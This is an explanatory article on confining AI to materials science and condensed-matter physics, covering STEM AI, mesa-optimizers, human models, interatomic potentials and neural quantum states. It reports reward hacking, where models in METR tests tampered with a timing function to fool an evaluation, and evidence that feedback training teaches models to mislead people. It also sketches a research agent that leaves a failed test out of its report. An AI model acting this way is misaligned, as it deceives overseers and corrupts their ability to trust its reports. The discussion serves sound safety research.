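# Materials Science and Condensed-Matter Physics as Domains for AI Without Agents

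## Confining AI to science, and the kinds of AI used on materials

Materials science and condensed-matter physics study the structure and behavior of solids and liquids. Researchers now use artificial intelligence to estimate the properties of compounds that nobody has made, propose new crystals and steer laboratory robots. The two fields are also relevant to a debate in AI safety, where some researchers have suggested that an advanced AI system would be less dangerous if its developers trained it only on technical problems and left out information about people. Atoms and electrons have no goals, so a system that deals only with them might never need to represent anyone with goals. Confinement means training an AI system on one technical domain and asking it only about that domain.

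### Agents, mesa-optimizers and human models

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A firm that sets steel prices is an agent, but the iron atoms in the steel are not. It can be hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its designers optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching that produced it. By this standard, most image classifiers have a purpose but no goal. Because the test concerns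 internal structure, observing a system's behavior is not enough to show whether it passes.

Training a neural network is itself a search, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve a score. The trained network may sometimes run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and point out that its objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network that searches for red things will score as well as one that searches for doors, but it will score worse in mazes where the doors are blue.

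A human model is a part of an AI system that predicts or represents how people think, choose or approve. In their essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

Agent-free AI answers technical questions without pursuing goals or modeling anyone who does. A program that predicts a melting point from a crystal structure would qualify, but a chatbot that gives the same answer would not, because its training text contains a lot of information about how people think. A system that only partly meets the definition is called "low-agent".

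### The STEM AI proposal

The best-known version of confinement is STEM AI, which Hubinger (2020) described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Developers would "train a model purely on abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems" and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a trained network computes internally, to make sure that the model is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox of technical problems. The inspection matters because developers cannot tell what a model has come to represent from its restricted training set alone.

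STEM AI is less restrictive than agent-free AI. It aims to avoid modeling humans, but a system could do that and still search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger contrasted it with microscope AI, another proposal on his list, in which people study what a predictive model has learned instead of building an agent to act on it. He expected a model without detailed knowledge of people to be less able to trick them, though he doubted that confining it to STEM would be enough on its own. His examples of suitable problems were theorem proving, protein folding and nanotechnology.

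He put every proposal on the list through the same four tests:

- Outer alignment asks whether people would like the result if a model really did try to optimize the objective its developers train it on.
- Inner alignment asks whether training can guarantee that the model will in fact try to accomplish that objective, and not some other one.
- Training competitiveness asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford this way of training without throwing the lead away.
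- Performance competitiveness asks whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

### What the two sciences study

Materials scientists study how processing a material determines its structure, how the structure determines its properties, and how the properties determine its performance in use. For example, steel cooled quickly from a high temperature has a different arrangement of atoms than steel cooled slowly, which makes it harder and more brittle. Condensed-matter physicists study how the forces among enormous numbers of atoms and electrons produce the behavior of solids and liquids. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that the electrical resistance of mercury vanishes near absolute zero, and physicists took more than four decades to explain why.

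Materials science and condensed-matter physics overlap heavily, and the transistor belongs to both. They differ mainly in what counts as finished work. A physicist may be satisfied with explaining a phase of matter in an idealized lattice that no real substance matches, while a materials scientist wants a useful substance that people can make at a tolerable cost.

Both fields depend on density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy and properties. In principle the Schrödinger equation describes all the electrons in a solid, but the wave function of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so solving for it directly is infeasible for most materials. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in the 1960s that the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates, determines the properties of the lowest-energy state, and that the correct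 density is the one that minimizes the energy. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then replaced the real electrons, which repel one another, with imaginary independent electrons that have the same total density. A DFT program starts from a guessed density, calculates the potential it creates, solves the one-electron equations in that potential, computes a new density from the solutions, and repeats until the density stops changing. One part of the total energy, the exchange–correlation energy, has no known exact form for real materials, so every practical calculation approximates it. These approximations work well for many solids but less well for materials whose electrons interact strongly, and they often misjudge the band gap, the range of forbidden electron energies that insulators and semiconductors have and metals lack.

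Researchers use DFT energies to calculate a compound's energy above the hull, which is how much energy per atom the compound would release by decomposing into the most stable competing phases. A compound with a value of zero is predicted to be stable, but this does not guarantee synthesizability, which is whether a chemist can make it.

### Five kinds of materials AI

The AI systems used on these problems range from those that decide nothing for themselves to those that plan whole projects. The five kinds below are listed in that order.

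**Neural quantum states** are neural networks that represent a wave function. A row of L magnetic atoms, each with a spin that points up or down, has 2^L possible configurations, and the quantum state assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each one. For 40 atoms, that is about a trillion amplitudes. According to *Basis dependence of Neural Quantum States for the Transverse Field Ising Model* (2025), Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer had the founding idea of using a network to compute each amplitude when it is needed, instead of writing them all out. The network takes a configuration as input and outputs its amplitude. In *Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (2025), which deals with electrons hopping between the sites of a lattice, the input is the number of electrons on each site.

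The training signal is the energy. For any trial state ψ with adjustable parameters θ,

E(θ) = ⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ E₀,

where H is the Hamiltonian, the operator for the system's total energy, and E₀ is the true lowest energy. No choice of parameters can push the exact value of E(θ) below E₀, so a lower value is always a better estimate of it. Summing over a trillion configurations is impractical, so the program samples configurations with probability proportional to the squared size of their amplitudes, computes a "local energy" for each sample, averages the results and adjusts θ to bring the average down. Each local energy is cheap: in the Hubbard case the number of terms grows only in proportion to the size of the system. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026), a review of the method, describes the training as "usually not data driven", because nobody knows the target wave function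 in advance and so nobody can supply examples of it. A physicist still has to write down H and choose the network, but the method needs no database of earlier results.

**Interatomic potentials and property predictors.** An interatomic potential takes the types and positions of a set of atoms and gives their energy and the force on each atom. Researchers usually train it to reduce the mismatch between its energies and forces and those from DFT calculations. A simulation program can then call the potential millions of times to follow atoms as they vibrate, diffuse or melt, which would take far too much computation with DFT at every step. Errors in the DFT calculations carry over to the potential.

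A property predictor takes a composition or structure and gives one quantity, such as hardness or band gap. It is trained to reduce its error on labeled examples, which may come from calculation or experiment. *Materials Informatics* (Lookman, Liu and Gao, 2026) traces the method back several decades. One of its early examples is a neural network that the metallurgist Harry Bhadeshia and the information scientist David MacKay built in the 1990s to predict the toughness of steel welds. The network had fourteen inputs, including alloy composition, temperature and yield strength. They used it to study effects that no experiment could isolate, such as whether one microstructure of iron was better than another. The main attraction of today's versions is speed. Lookman and colleagues say that a DFT calculation in the 1990s took hours per structure on a supercomputer, while machine-learning models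 now predict properties in seconds.

**Generative models** propose candidate crystals, whereas property predictors need candidates supplied to them. Asking a generative model for a material with particular properties is called inverse design. The model takes random noise as input and, in many models, a design target, which is a property value or range that the proposed material must meet. It outputs a crystal structure, which consists of the shape of the repeating cell, the elements in it and the positions of the atoms.

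The training signal comes from known crystals, and its form depends on the type of model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, credit generative adversarial networks with making inverse design possible. These pair a network that produces candidates with one that tries to tell them from real examples, and each trains against the other. Variational autoencoders compress known structures into a short numerical code and learn to rebuild the structures from it. Many newer generators learn to remove noise added to real crystals. All of these methods reward resemblance to materials already in the data rather than performance in a use such as a battery. Researchers therefore filter the proposals afterwards, often with an interatomic potential and then with DFT, and decide which ones to try in the laboratory.

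**Software that picks the next experiment.** An autonomous laboratory is a robotic laboratory in which software chooses, runs and interprets experiments in a loop. The input to the choosing program is the record of experiments so far, with their settings and measured results. The output is the settings for the next one. Lookman and colleagues describe these laboratories as under the control of active-learning algorithms, which select the data they will learn from next. The program fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real experiment that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried setting. It then scores the options. A common score is the expected improvement,

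EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f_best)],

the average amount by which experiment x would beat the best result so far, counting a failure as zero. Suppose the hardest alloy yet measured scores 500. The surrogate puts alloy A at 505 with near certainty and gives alloy B an even chance of 460 or 540. Alloy A has an expected improvement of 5 and alloy B of 20, so the program makes B, although A has the higher predicted average. The new measurement updates the surrogate and is the training signal. Some laboratories use reinforcement learning instead, which trains a program on rewards that it collects over a sequence of decisions.

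This kind of system is the first to have something like agency, though only a little, and "low-agent" describes it well. The program searches through possible actions for the one with the highest score, so it is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. But its designers made it an optimizer on purpose, and they wrote both the score and the list of possible actions. The program also has no model of any person.

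A **research agent** is a language model that plans and carries out many research steps with tools. It takes in a goal in ordinary words, along with papers, data and the results its tools return. It produces a sequence of plans, code and instructions to other software, such as a DFT program, a crystal generator or the controls of a robotic laboratory.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large collections of text, most of it written by people, on all kinds of subjects. They may then train it on scientific papers, then on examples of following instructions, then with rewards for completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues want success in finding and validating new, useful materials to shape every stage, including the choice of the original text. They propose this as a direction for the field and claim only that such a reward would suffice in principle. They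 also acknowledge that rewards can go wrong. In tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, leading models tried to fool the evaluation by tampering with the function that reports the time. Reward hacking like this means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

### Three questions in dispute

"AI for materials" includes both networks that compute amplitudes and language models that run laboratories, and the networks are far easier to confine to science. Whether the systems that matter most could also be confined depends on three disputed questions. The first is whether the task can exclude people. People select the data, set the design target and want the material for a purpose, and a system that serves their purposes well may end up having to represent the people themselves. The second is whether capability alone brings goals, since a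 model trained hard enough on physics might become a mesa-optimizer even with no data about people. The third is whether the domain is valuable enough. If better materials could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, developers would give up little by staying within the domain. If not, somebody will build a more general system anyway.

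## The case that materials and condensed matter are the safest domain

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes an AI that is expert on matter and largely ignorant of minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name recalls the behaviorist psychologists, who studied what people do without describing what goes on in their heads.

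The case for an AI that does not model minds is that many of the feared failures require a good model of some mind. An AI will struggle to manipulate its programmers if it cannot predict how they will react, and it will find self-improvement harder if it cannot reason about AI systems. A very detailed model of a person might even be conscious and able to suffer, a danger that Arbital calls mindcrime. An AI without such models could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Arbital holds that this would be enough for some game-changing achievements, whereas many other restrictions would leave an AI too weak for them. The designers would still have to solve most of the other control problems, such as getting the AI to accept correction, and they would lose some obvious ways of teaching it what people want.

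Arbital outlines two AI designs. The first may rewrite itself and has internal checks that detect when a modeling problem is about to become a problem about minds. The second runs known algorithms, does not improve itself and has only the abilities its designers chose. Most materials software already resembles the second design. An interatomic potential, for example, has a fixed form and a single ability.

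An anonymous commenter on the entry doubts that the idea will ever matter. The commenter would be shocked if developers gave up so much capability for safety, and also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can control only until it starts thinking about them, since such a fault would point to a deeper problem. The objection about lost capability is weak for interatomic potentials, which never needed a model of a mind.

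### People in the task and mesa-optimizers

Arbital's concern is what an AI could do with a model of a mind. Hubinger and colleagues add that learning such a model could change what kind of system the AI is. People often choose by comparing options against something they want, so a network that predicts people may need an internal process for making such comparisons. It could then use that process to select its own outputs, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. In an extreme case, predicting human behavior might require a process much like human judgment, with its own motives. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that tasks that "do not benefit from human modeling seem less likely to produce mesa-optimizers".

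This condition excludes more tasks than it seems to. If people generated the training data, a model of those people helps to predict the data, even when the task is about something else. For instance, a network that fills gaps in published hardness tables might improve by learning which alloys metallurgists like to report. A network trained on DFT energies has much less to gain from modeling people. People choose which structures to calculate, but for a given structure and settings the program returns the same energy whoever runs it.

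The argument is a hypothesis that Hubinger and colleagues supported with theory but no experiments. They wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

They also suggested keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted, and pointed to the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It proposed getting general capability from many separate AI services, and argued that even high-level design work divides into subtasks that are not agent-like. The search for new crystals divides easily in this way, with one program proposing structures, another computing energies and a third comparing the candidates with known compounds. But Drexler expected the services to draw on strong models of what people approve of, and he thought a system could know a great deal about the world while keeping to a bounded task. His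 work therefore supports splitting up the task more than it supports leaving information about people out of the training data.

### Independent audits and bugs

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant ask how much people should trust an answer because it looks good. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. When its developers test it on invented city data, it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. An AI with a model of human approval may have tailored the designs to please the judges, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good if the AI has no such model. Kumar and Garrabrant call this an independent audit.

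Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 candidate designs are good, and that reviewers approve all 10 along with 2 percent of the bad ones, or about 20. An approved design then has a one in three chance of being good. Now suppose the AI knows the reviewers' blind spots well enough to get half of the bad designs approved, or about 495. An approved design then has only about a 2 percent chance of being good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

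Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a design, engineers adjust the system and try again. Repeating this favors systems whose flaws reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when engineers revise the system, while an AI with a model of its judges can apply it throughout its own optimization.

In materials science, a calculation or a measurement can check a model's output. DFT is only a partly independent check on an interatomic potential, because the potential was trained to reproduce DFT results. A new DFT calculation will catch the potential's own mistakes but not the ones it inherited from DFT, and finding those requires a measurement on a real sample. But these shared errors are about how electrons behave, and nothing in the training rewards the potential for working out what would persuade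 a chemist.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, the system will minimize what it should maximize. A system meant to satisfy human preferences will then look for what people least want, whereas one meant to find stable crystals will list unstable compounds, and the first DFT check will reveal the error. They add that a system with an accurate model of people differs only slightly in design from one that manipulates them, so a small mistake could have serious consequences.

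They also expect systems that model people to be more likely to contain unintended agent-like parts, because people are agents. This is close to the argument about mesa-optimizers, and Garrabrant co-wrote both works. But he and Kumar think the increase in risk is small, so the case for avoiding human models depends mainly on the arguments about audits and bugs. They concede that useful tasks are hard to specify without such models.

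Garrabrant later put more weight on a reason the essay had left out, which is how well people can oversee an AI's thinking. If the AI is allowed to think about people, an inspector has to distinguish harmless thoughts about them from manipulative ones, which Garrabrant saw no hope of doing in a superintelligent system. If it is not allowed to, the inspector only has to tell whether it is thinking about people or physics. He guessed that twenty years of serious effort might make this possible. He was not sure the physics-only approach was safer overall, because an AI that learned to reason without human guidance might do so in ways people find hard to follow.

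An interatomic potential is far easier to inspect than the systems Garrabrant had in mind, because it is not trained on text and cannot communicate with people.

### How a potential is trained and where the optimization happens

The training data for potentials are largely a by-product of other work. Before recording a crystal's energy, a DFT program usually relaxes the crystal, moving its atoms until the forces on them nearly vanish. It computes the energy and forces at every step. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023), in *Matbench Discovery*, report that the Materials Project, a public database, holds records of these steps for about 154,000 crystals.

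A typical measure of the mismatch between a network and these records is

L(θ) = Σₛ [ w_E (E_θ(s) − E_DFT(s))² + w_F Σᵢ |F_θ,ᵢ(s) − F_DFT,ᵢ(s)|² ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, s runs over the recorded snapshots, i runs over the atoms in each snapshot, and the weights w_E and w_F set how much each kind of error counts. The forces carry most of the information. A snapshot of 50 atoms has one energy but 150 force components, because each atom's force has three. Many potentials output only the energy and obtain each force from its slope, Fᵢ = −∂E_θ/∂rᵢ, which keeps the two consistent.

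According to *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026), the interatomic potential MACE-MP-0 covers 89 elements and was trained on Materials Project calculations. A related series, MACE-OFF23, covers neutral organic molecules made from ten elements and was trained on quantum calculations on molecules. The training targets for both are physical quantities and include no human ratings or choices.

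A potential only evaluates the arrangement it receives. To find the stable arrangement of a candidate crystal, a researcher runs a separate program around it:

1. The program gives the network the starting positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell.
2. The network returns the energy, the force on each atom and the stress on the cell.
3. An optimization routine, such as FIRE or L-BFGS, uses the forces and stress to move the atoms and reshape the cell so that the energy falls.
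4. The program repeats these steps until the forces drop below a chosen threshold, and then records the final energy.

The same procedure works whether DFT or a neural network supplies the forces. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) used DFT and the standard conjugate-gradient routine to relax crystals until the force fell to 0.03 electronvolts per angstrom. *Thermodynamics of proton insertion across the perovskite-brownmillerite transition in La0.5Sr0.5CoO3-δ* (2025), a study of hydrogen in a cobalt oxide, used the same threshold with the learned potential UMA.

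Hubinger and colleagues suggest this division of labor as a possible way to discourage mesa-optimizers. If programmers write the search by hand and the network supplies only the objective, learning to search would improve the network's performance less. The relaxation routine is an optimizer by their definition, but programmers can read its code, and it can change only the positions of the simulated atoms and the shape of the cell. The network could still contain a search of its own.

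Each atom in a crystal responds to the forces acting on it at that moment, although physicists also say that the crystal "minimizes its energy", as if it were an agent. As the crystal loses energy to its surroundings, the atoms settle near positions where those forces balance. Nothing in the crystal represents other arrangements or compares them, so it is no more an optimizer than Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. Graphite has a lower energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond does not turn into graphite under those conditions because its atoms would first have to pass through arrangements of higher energy. An agent that wanted the lowest energy could foresee the gain and look for a way to get to the lower-energy arrangement.

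### A stability calculation

Once a program has relaxed a crystal, it can calculate the energy above the hull. Suppose elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and the known compound AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A researcher wants to know whether A₃B would be stable. Its main competitor is a mixture of A and AB:

A₃B → 2A + AB.

Half of the four atoms end up in pure A and half in AB, so the mixture's energy is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.50) = −0.25 eV per atom. On a graph of energy against composition, this value lies on the straight line between A and AB. The hull consists of the lowest such lines.

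If the potential gives A₃B an energy of −0.20, the compound lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and should decompose. If the energy is −0.30, A₃B lies 0.05 below the old hull and is a new stable phase. The hull then passes through A₃B, so its energy above the hull becomes zero. To quantify such a compound's stability, *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) measures its distance from the hull formed by all other compositions, which here is −0.05.

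This calculation includes no people, but its result depends on which compounds people already know about. Suppose somebody later finds A₂B at −0.45 eV per atom. The hull at A₃B's composition then falls to about −0.34, so A₃B, at −0.30, is no longer stable. *Space Group Conditional Flow Matching* (2025) describes its hull as an approximation that may contain no points on the true hull.

Small errors can also change the result. If the true energy of A₃B is −0.20, a potential that puts it 0.06 eV too low will wrongly predict that it is stable. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) found that some leading potentials put energies too low, and that adding many distorted structures to the training data did not fix this. A search that keeps the lowest predictions tends to collect such errors.

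Riebesell and colleagues tested potentials by giving each model unrelaxed crystals and comparing its predictions of stability with DFT results. In the December 2024 version of the benchmark, the potentials had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that a model found every stable crystal and raised no false alarms. Among their first 10,000 predictions of stability, the best potentials were right up to six times as often as random selection. They are useful filters but still make many mistakes, which DFT can catch without anyone having to judge how convincing a proposal looks.

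### Neural quantum states and the Hamiltonian

A neural quantum state needs even less from people than a potential does, because the Hamiltonian supplies the entire training signal. A very small example shows how. One electron can sit on a left site or a right site, and t sets the strength of hopping between them. Let the amplitudes be cos θ on the left and sin θ on the right, so that the single number θ plays the part of the network's parameters. The energy is

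E(θ) = −2t cos θ sin θ = −t sin 2θ.

At θ = 15° the energy is −0.5t. Training adjusts θ to lower the energy until θ reaches 45°, where the energy is −t, the exact answer. The program can also estimate how far the state is from exact by comparing the local energies, which are −t tan θ on the left site and −t / tan θ on the right. At 15° these are about −0.27t and −3.73t, but at 45° both equal −t. In any exact solution all the local energies are equal, so a variance above zero shows that the state is still approximate.

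Larger problems follow the same principle. The Hubbard model, which physicists use to study copper-oxide superconductors, has the Hamiltonian

H = −t × (hops between neighbors) − t′ × (hops across a diagonal) + U × (doubly occupied sites).

In *Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States*, Rende, Viteritti and Georges (2026) set t = 1, t′ = −0.2 and U = 8 and removed one electron for every eight sites. Their largest lattice had 24 × 24 sites and 504 electrons. Those electrons can be arranged in roughly 10³⁴⁰ ways, and the network represented the amplitudes of these arrangements with about half a million parameters. Training on this lattice started from a network they had already trained on a 20 × 20 lattice and took 2,000 GPU hours.

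On the 16 × 16 lattice, the network reached an energy of −0.7441 per site. The best earlier network reached −0.7430, and lower is better. Rende and colleagues concluded that the model superconducts at these settings. Their measure of superconducting order, extrapolated to an infinite lattice, was 0.022, which agrees within error with an earlier estimate from a different numerical method. They also ran the network on a simpler version of the model for which exact results exist, and the network's spin correlations matched those results. These checks come close to the independent audits that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

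The physicist's choice of network can still bias the result. Rende and colleagues built in the assumption that every lattice site is equivalent. When they removed it, two runs from different random starting points got stuck in different striped patterns with higher energies, and such patterns typically show little or no superconductivity. The review *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* notes that groups with comparable energies have disagreed about the nature of the ground state. The energies −0.7441 and −0.7430 differ by only about 0.15 percent, so the choice of network can determine which phase a calculation finds. But this bias concerns electrons, and another group can expose it by finding a lower energy.

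*Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* also offers some evidence on how easily people can inspect a physics-only network. It examines the network's attention heads, which weigh how much each lattice site matters to every other site. With one electron per site, one head focused on nearby sites, another focused on the four neighbors to which an electron can hop, and a third followed the checkerboard pattern of alternating spins. A fourth had a more complex pattern that the researchers could describe only loosely. Garrabrant's proposal would require showing that a powerful general reasoner contains no thoughts about people, which is much harder.

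### Drug design, epidemiology and chip design

Other technical fields also seem to have little to do with people, but agents can appear in what they study, in their data, or in the score developers use to judge an answer.

| Field | Thing studied | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and condensed matter | Atoms and electrons | Calculated energies and forces, or none | Energy, error in forces, distance from the hull |
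| Drug design | Molecules and proteins, later patients | Binding measurements, later trial records | Binding strength, later patients' health and regulators' approval |
| Epidemiology | Diseases spreading among people | Tests and reports that depend on people's choices | Accuracy about cases that depend on behavior |
| Chip design | Transistors and wires | Circuits that engineers designed | Speed, power and area, sometimes resistance to attackers |

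Epidemiology has agents in all three places. People decide whether to travel, meet or stay at home, and a published forecast can change those decisions. An accurate forecaster may therefore have to model how people will respond to the forecast.

Chip design is closer to materials science because software can calculate a circuit's speed and power use. But the example designs reflect the habits of the engineers who made them, and some chips, such as those in bank cards, have to withstand attacks by thieves.

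Whether drug design is free of agents depends on the stage of the work. A clinical trial involves patients who may skip doses and doctors who judge whether the patients have improved. Predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein involves neither, and a model that does only this can be called agent-free almost as justifiably as an interatomic potential.

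## The case that human purposes return with any useful task

Even when the subject, the data and the score don't involve people, a person has posed the question, and people want new materials for particular uses. A request for a better battery material reveals something about the people requesting it, such as what they can afford and which hazards they will accept. Without any of this information, a system cannot favor useful materials over useless ones. The objection to confinement is that a system good at useful tasks will therefore end up with a model of the people it serves.

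### Difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on AI without human models, but they listed four difficulties with it.

The first is usefulness. A system that learns from human preferences learns directly what people find useful. Without a human model, somebody must first specify the useful task precisely, in terms that do not depend on people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that people must either do this themselves or use systems that do not model people. Even a complete solution to the specified task may not help much. They imagine an AI that has mastered atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and ask how anybody would get from there to a better future. A perfect crystal finder would raise the same question on a smaller scale, because a list of every stable compound does not show which ones are worth making.

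The second difficulty they raise is that models of humans can be implicit. Tasks that look independent of people still carry a little information about their origins. A puzzle contains clues about its designer, especially if the designer adapted it from a problem that matters to people. A request for a battery that works between −20 and 60 °C is a clue to where its users live.

Kumar and Garrabrant call the third difficulty specification competitiveness. People who write down an explicit objective usually leave out something they care about. This is one reason AI researchers have moved toward indirect instructions, which leave the machine to work out exactly what to do. The two found it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modeling people. A team that writes every requirement by hand may therefore fall behind a team whose system infers what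 its users mean.

The last difficulty is performance competitiveness. Some parts of human thinking may be worth copying for the skill they provide, but a system that copies them may also acquire human preferences. For example, a system that imitates an experienced chemist to learn which reaction to try next may also learn which reactions the chemist finds tedious.

These difficulties don't matter much for an interatomic potential, because its developers can define its whole objective as minimizing the mismatch with DFT. They are much more serious for a system that has to decide which material would be worth having.

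### Shah's scale and feedback on reasoning

Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether human modeling is a good idea, then either do it very well or not at all. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, treats it as a matter of degree. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 in a conversation that Rob Bensinger (2021) published as an edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah's main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends primarily on what people are trying to get it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A reader of the transcript suggested that an intermediate system might have unlimited skill at physical tasks but be able to model people's social thinking only up to the level of a five-year-old.

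Garrabrant replied that feedback can bring information about people into a task that otherwise doesn't involve them. He and Shah were discussing iterated distillation and amplification, a training method in which an AI repeatedly learns from human experts who work with AI helpers. Even if the experts only solve differential equations, Garrabrant said, they also have to oversee the AI, and their oversight carries a lot of information about what people are like.

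Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on process, meaning the reasoning that led to a result. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on process cannot, because nobody has a correct and human-independent way of giving it. Suppose an AI proposes adding manganese to a battery material. Measuring how much charge the battery holds after 500 cycles gives feedback on the result. A chemist who reads the AI's reasons and marks them as sound or weak gives feedback on the process, and the marks will partly reflect the chemist's training and taste.

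Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by about ten, but would add only about 1 percent in a sales or marketing system. He said he had made up the ten. The two figures also apply to very different starting amounts. Suppose a physics task starts with 1 unit of information about people and a marketing task with 900. Process feedback would then add 9 units to each, leaving the physics system with 10 and the marketing system with 909. Even after a tenfold increase, the physics system would have far less information about people than the marketing system. Garrabrant thought the feedback mattered even where it added little information, because it still seemed to bring the system somewhat closer to manipulation.

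Shah pointed out that developers could avoid the problem by scoring results automatically, and materials science has unusually many automatic scores. But he and Garrabrant agreed that methods such as iterated distillation and amplification would then lose much of their appeal, since people are supposed to oversee the AI by giving feedback on its reasoning. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called this the main argument against avoiding human models. An AI whose thinking people oversee is likely to learn about those people to satisfy them.

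The two also disagreed about how far science without human models could go. Shah thought that AI could almost certainly do some superhuman scientific work this way, and gave DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as an example. He thought it unlikely that an AI could be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from people how to reason seemed much easier than discovering it from scratch. Garrabrant was less sure that people had so much to teach, and suggested that developers might learn as much from ideas about how a perfect decision-maker would work.

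Despite these doubts, Shah in his summary supported steering AI toward tasks such as physics and engineering and away from ones such as sales and marketing. He considered this roughly separate from technical safety research, where he wanted much more work on oversight. His position is compatible with choosing materials science as a domain, but not with relying on that choice to make a powerful system safe.

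### Information, models, incentives and manipulation

The debate runs together four things: information about people in the data, a working model of people, an incentive to build such a model, and the ability to manipulate. A battery cathode shows how they differ. The cathode is the positive electrode, and in a lithium-ion battery it takes up lithium as the battery discharges. For a cathode that goes from MO₂ to LiMO₂, where M is a metal, the average voltage against lithium metal is

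V = [E(MO₂) + E(Li) − E(LiMO₂)] / e,

where each E is an energy per formula unit and e is the size of the electron's charge. If the empty cathode and the lithium metal together have 3.9 eV more energy than the filled cathode, the average voltage is 3.9 volts.

This formula doesn't include anyone's wishes, but the data may still contain information about people. Suppose a database lists 2,000 cathodes with cobalt and only ten with thallium, which is highly toxic. A reader could infer from the counts that chemists prefer to work with cobalt. A network trained on the database may or may not use those counts.

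A working model of people, or human model, might predict whether a battery maker would buy a proposed cathode compound. A network that only predicts the compound's voltage could do so perfectly without this ability, since the voltage doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the compound.

A system has an incentive to model people when doing so would improve its training score. Whether it would depends on how developers score the answers as well as on the data. A network scored on its voltage error gains very little from modeling battery makers. But if a system trained on the same database writes proposals for new cathodes and a panel of engineers rates them, predicting the panel's ratings helps with every proposal.

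Language models already know a great deal about people from their training text, but research shows that the score used to train them needs separate attention. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that optimizing for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. It also cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that, when raters see only part of what happened, such training can encourage a system to make its performance look better than it is. This evidence does not come from materials models, but a cathode developer who replaced measured voltages with reviewers' ratings would create the same kind of incentive.

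To manipulate people, a system needs a sufficiently accurate model of them and a way to influence them. A research agent that writes a report on a cathode could leave out a failed endurance test because it predicts that the reviewer won't ask about it. A program that returns a single voltage has very little opportunity to manipulate the reviewer, even if part of it could predict the reviewer's behavior.

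The objection shows that a useful task carries information about people. It also shows an incentive in the very broad sense that Shah allowed, in which any system needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. But that sense also covers a thermostat, which must be set to the temperature people want. The objection does not show that a cathode model would score better by predicting anything about people beyond what its target already specifies, that it would contain a working model of people, or that it could manipulate them.

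The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason not to dismiss the leaked information. His essay *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers an AI trained to answer questions honestly, for which predicting what a person would say may be easier. Hiding information about people could make that prediction harder. Christiano doubted that this would work well, because human-made objects reveal something about how people reason and which concepts they find natural, and an AI could use this to predict their answers. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but he disliked any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps improving. Shah had a related worry that systems far more capable than people might seek out the missing facts.

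Christiano's argument applies most directly to an AI that answers in words and learns from human judgments of its answers. It applies less to a cathode model that learns from calculated energies, because predicting what a person would say does not make the model's predicted energies more accurate. The argument would apply more if the developers later trained the same model to explain its choices to engineers.

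### Translating wishes into numbers

Supporters of confinement can reply that people should translate their purposes into technical requirements. Engineers who want a cheap battery for delivery vans in a hot country can decide what this means for the cathode and give the system only the resulting numbers, such as a minimum voltage and a maximum cobalt content. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for this arrangement.

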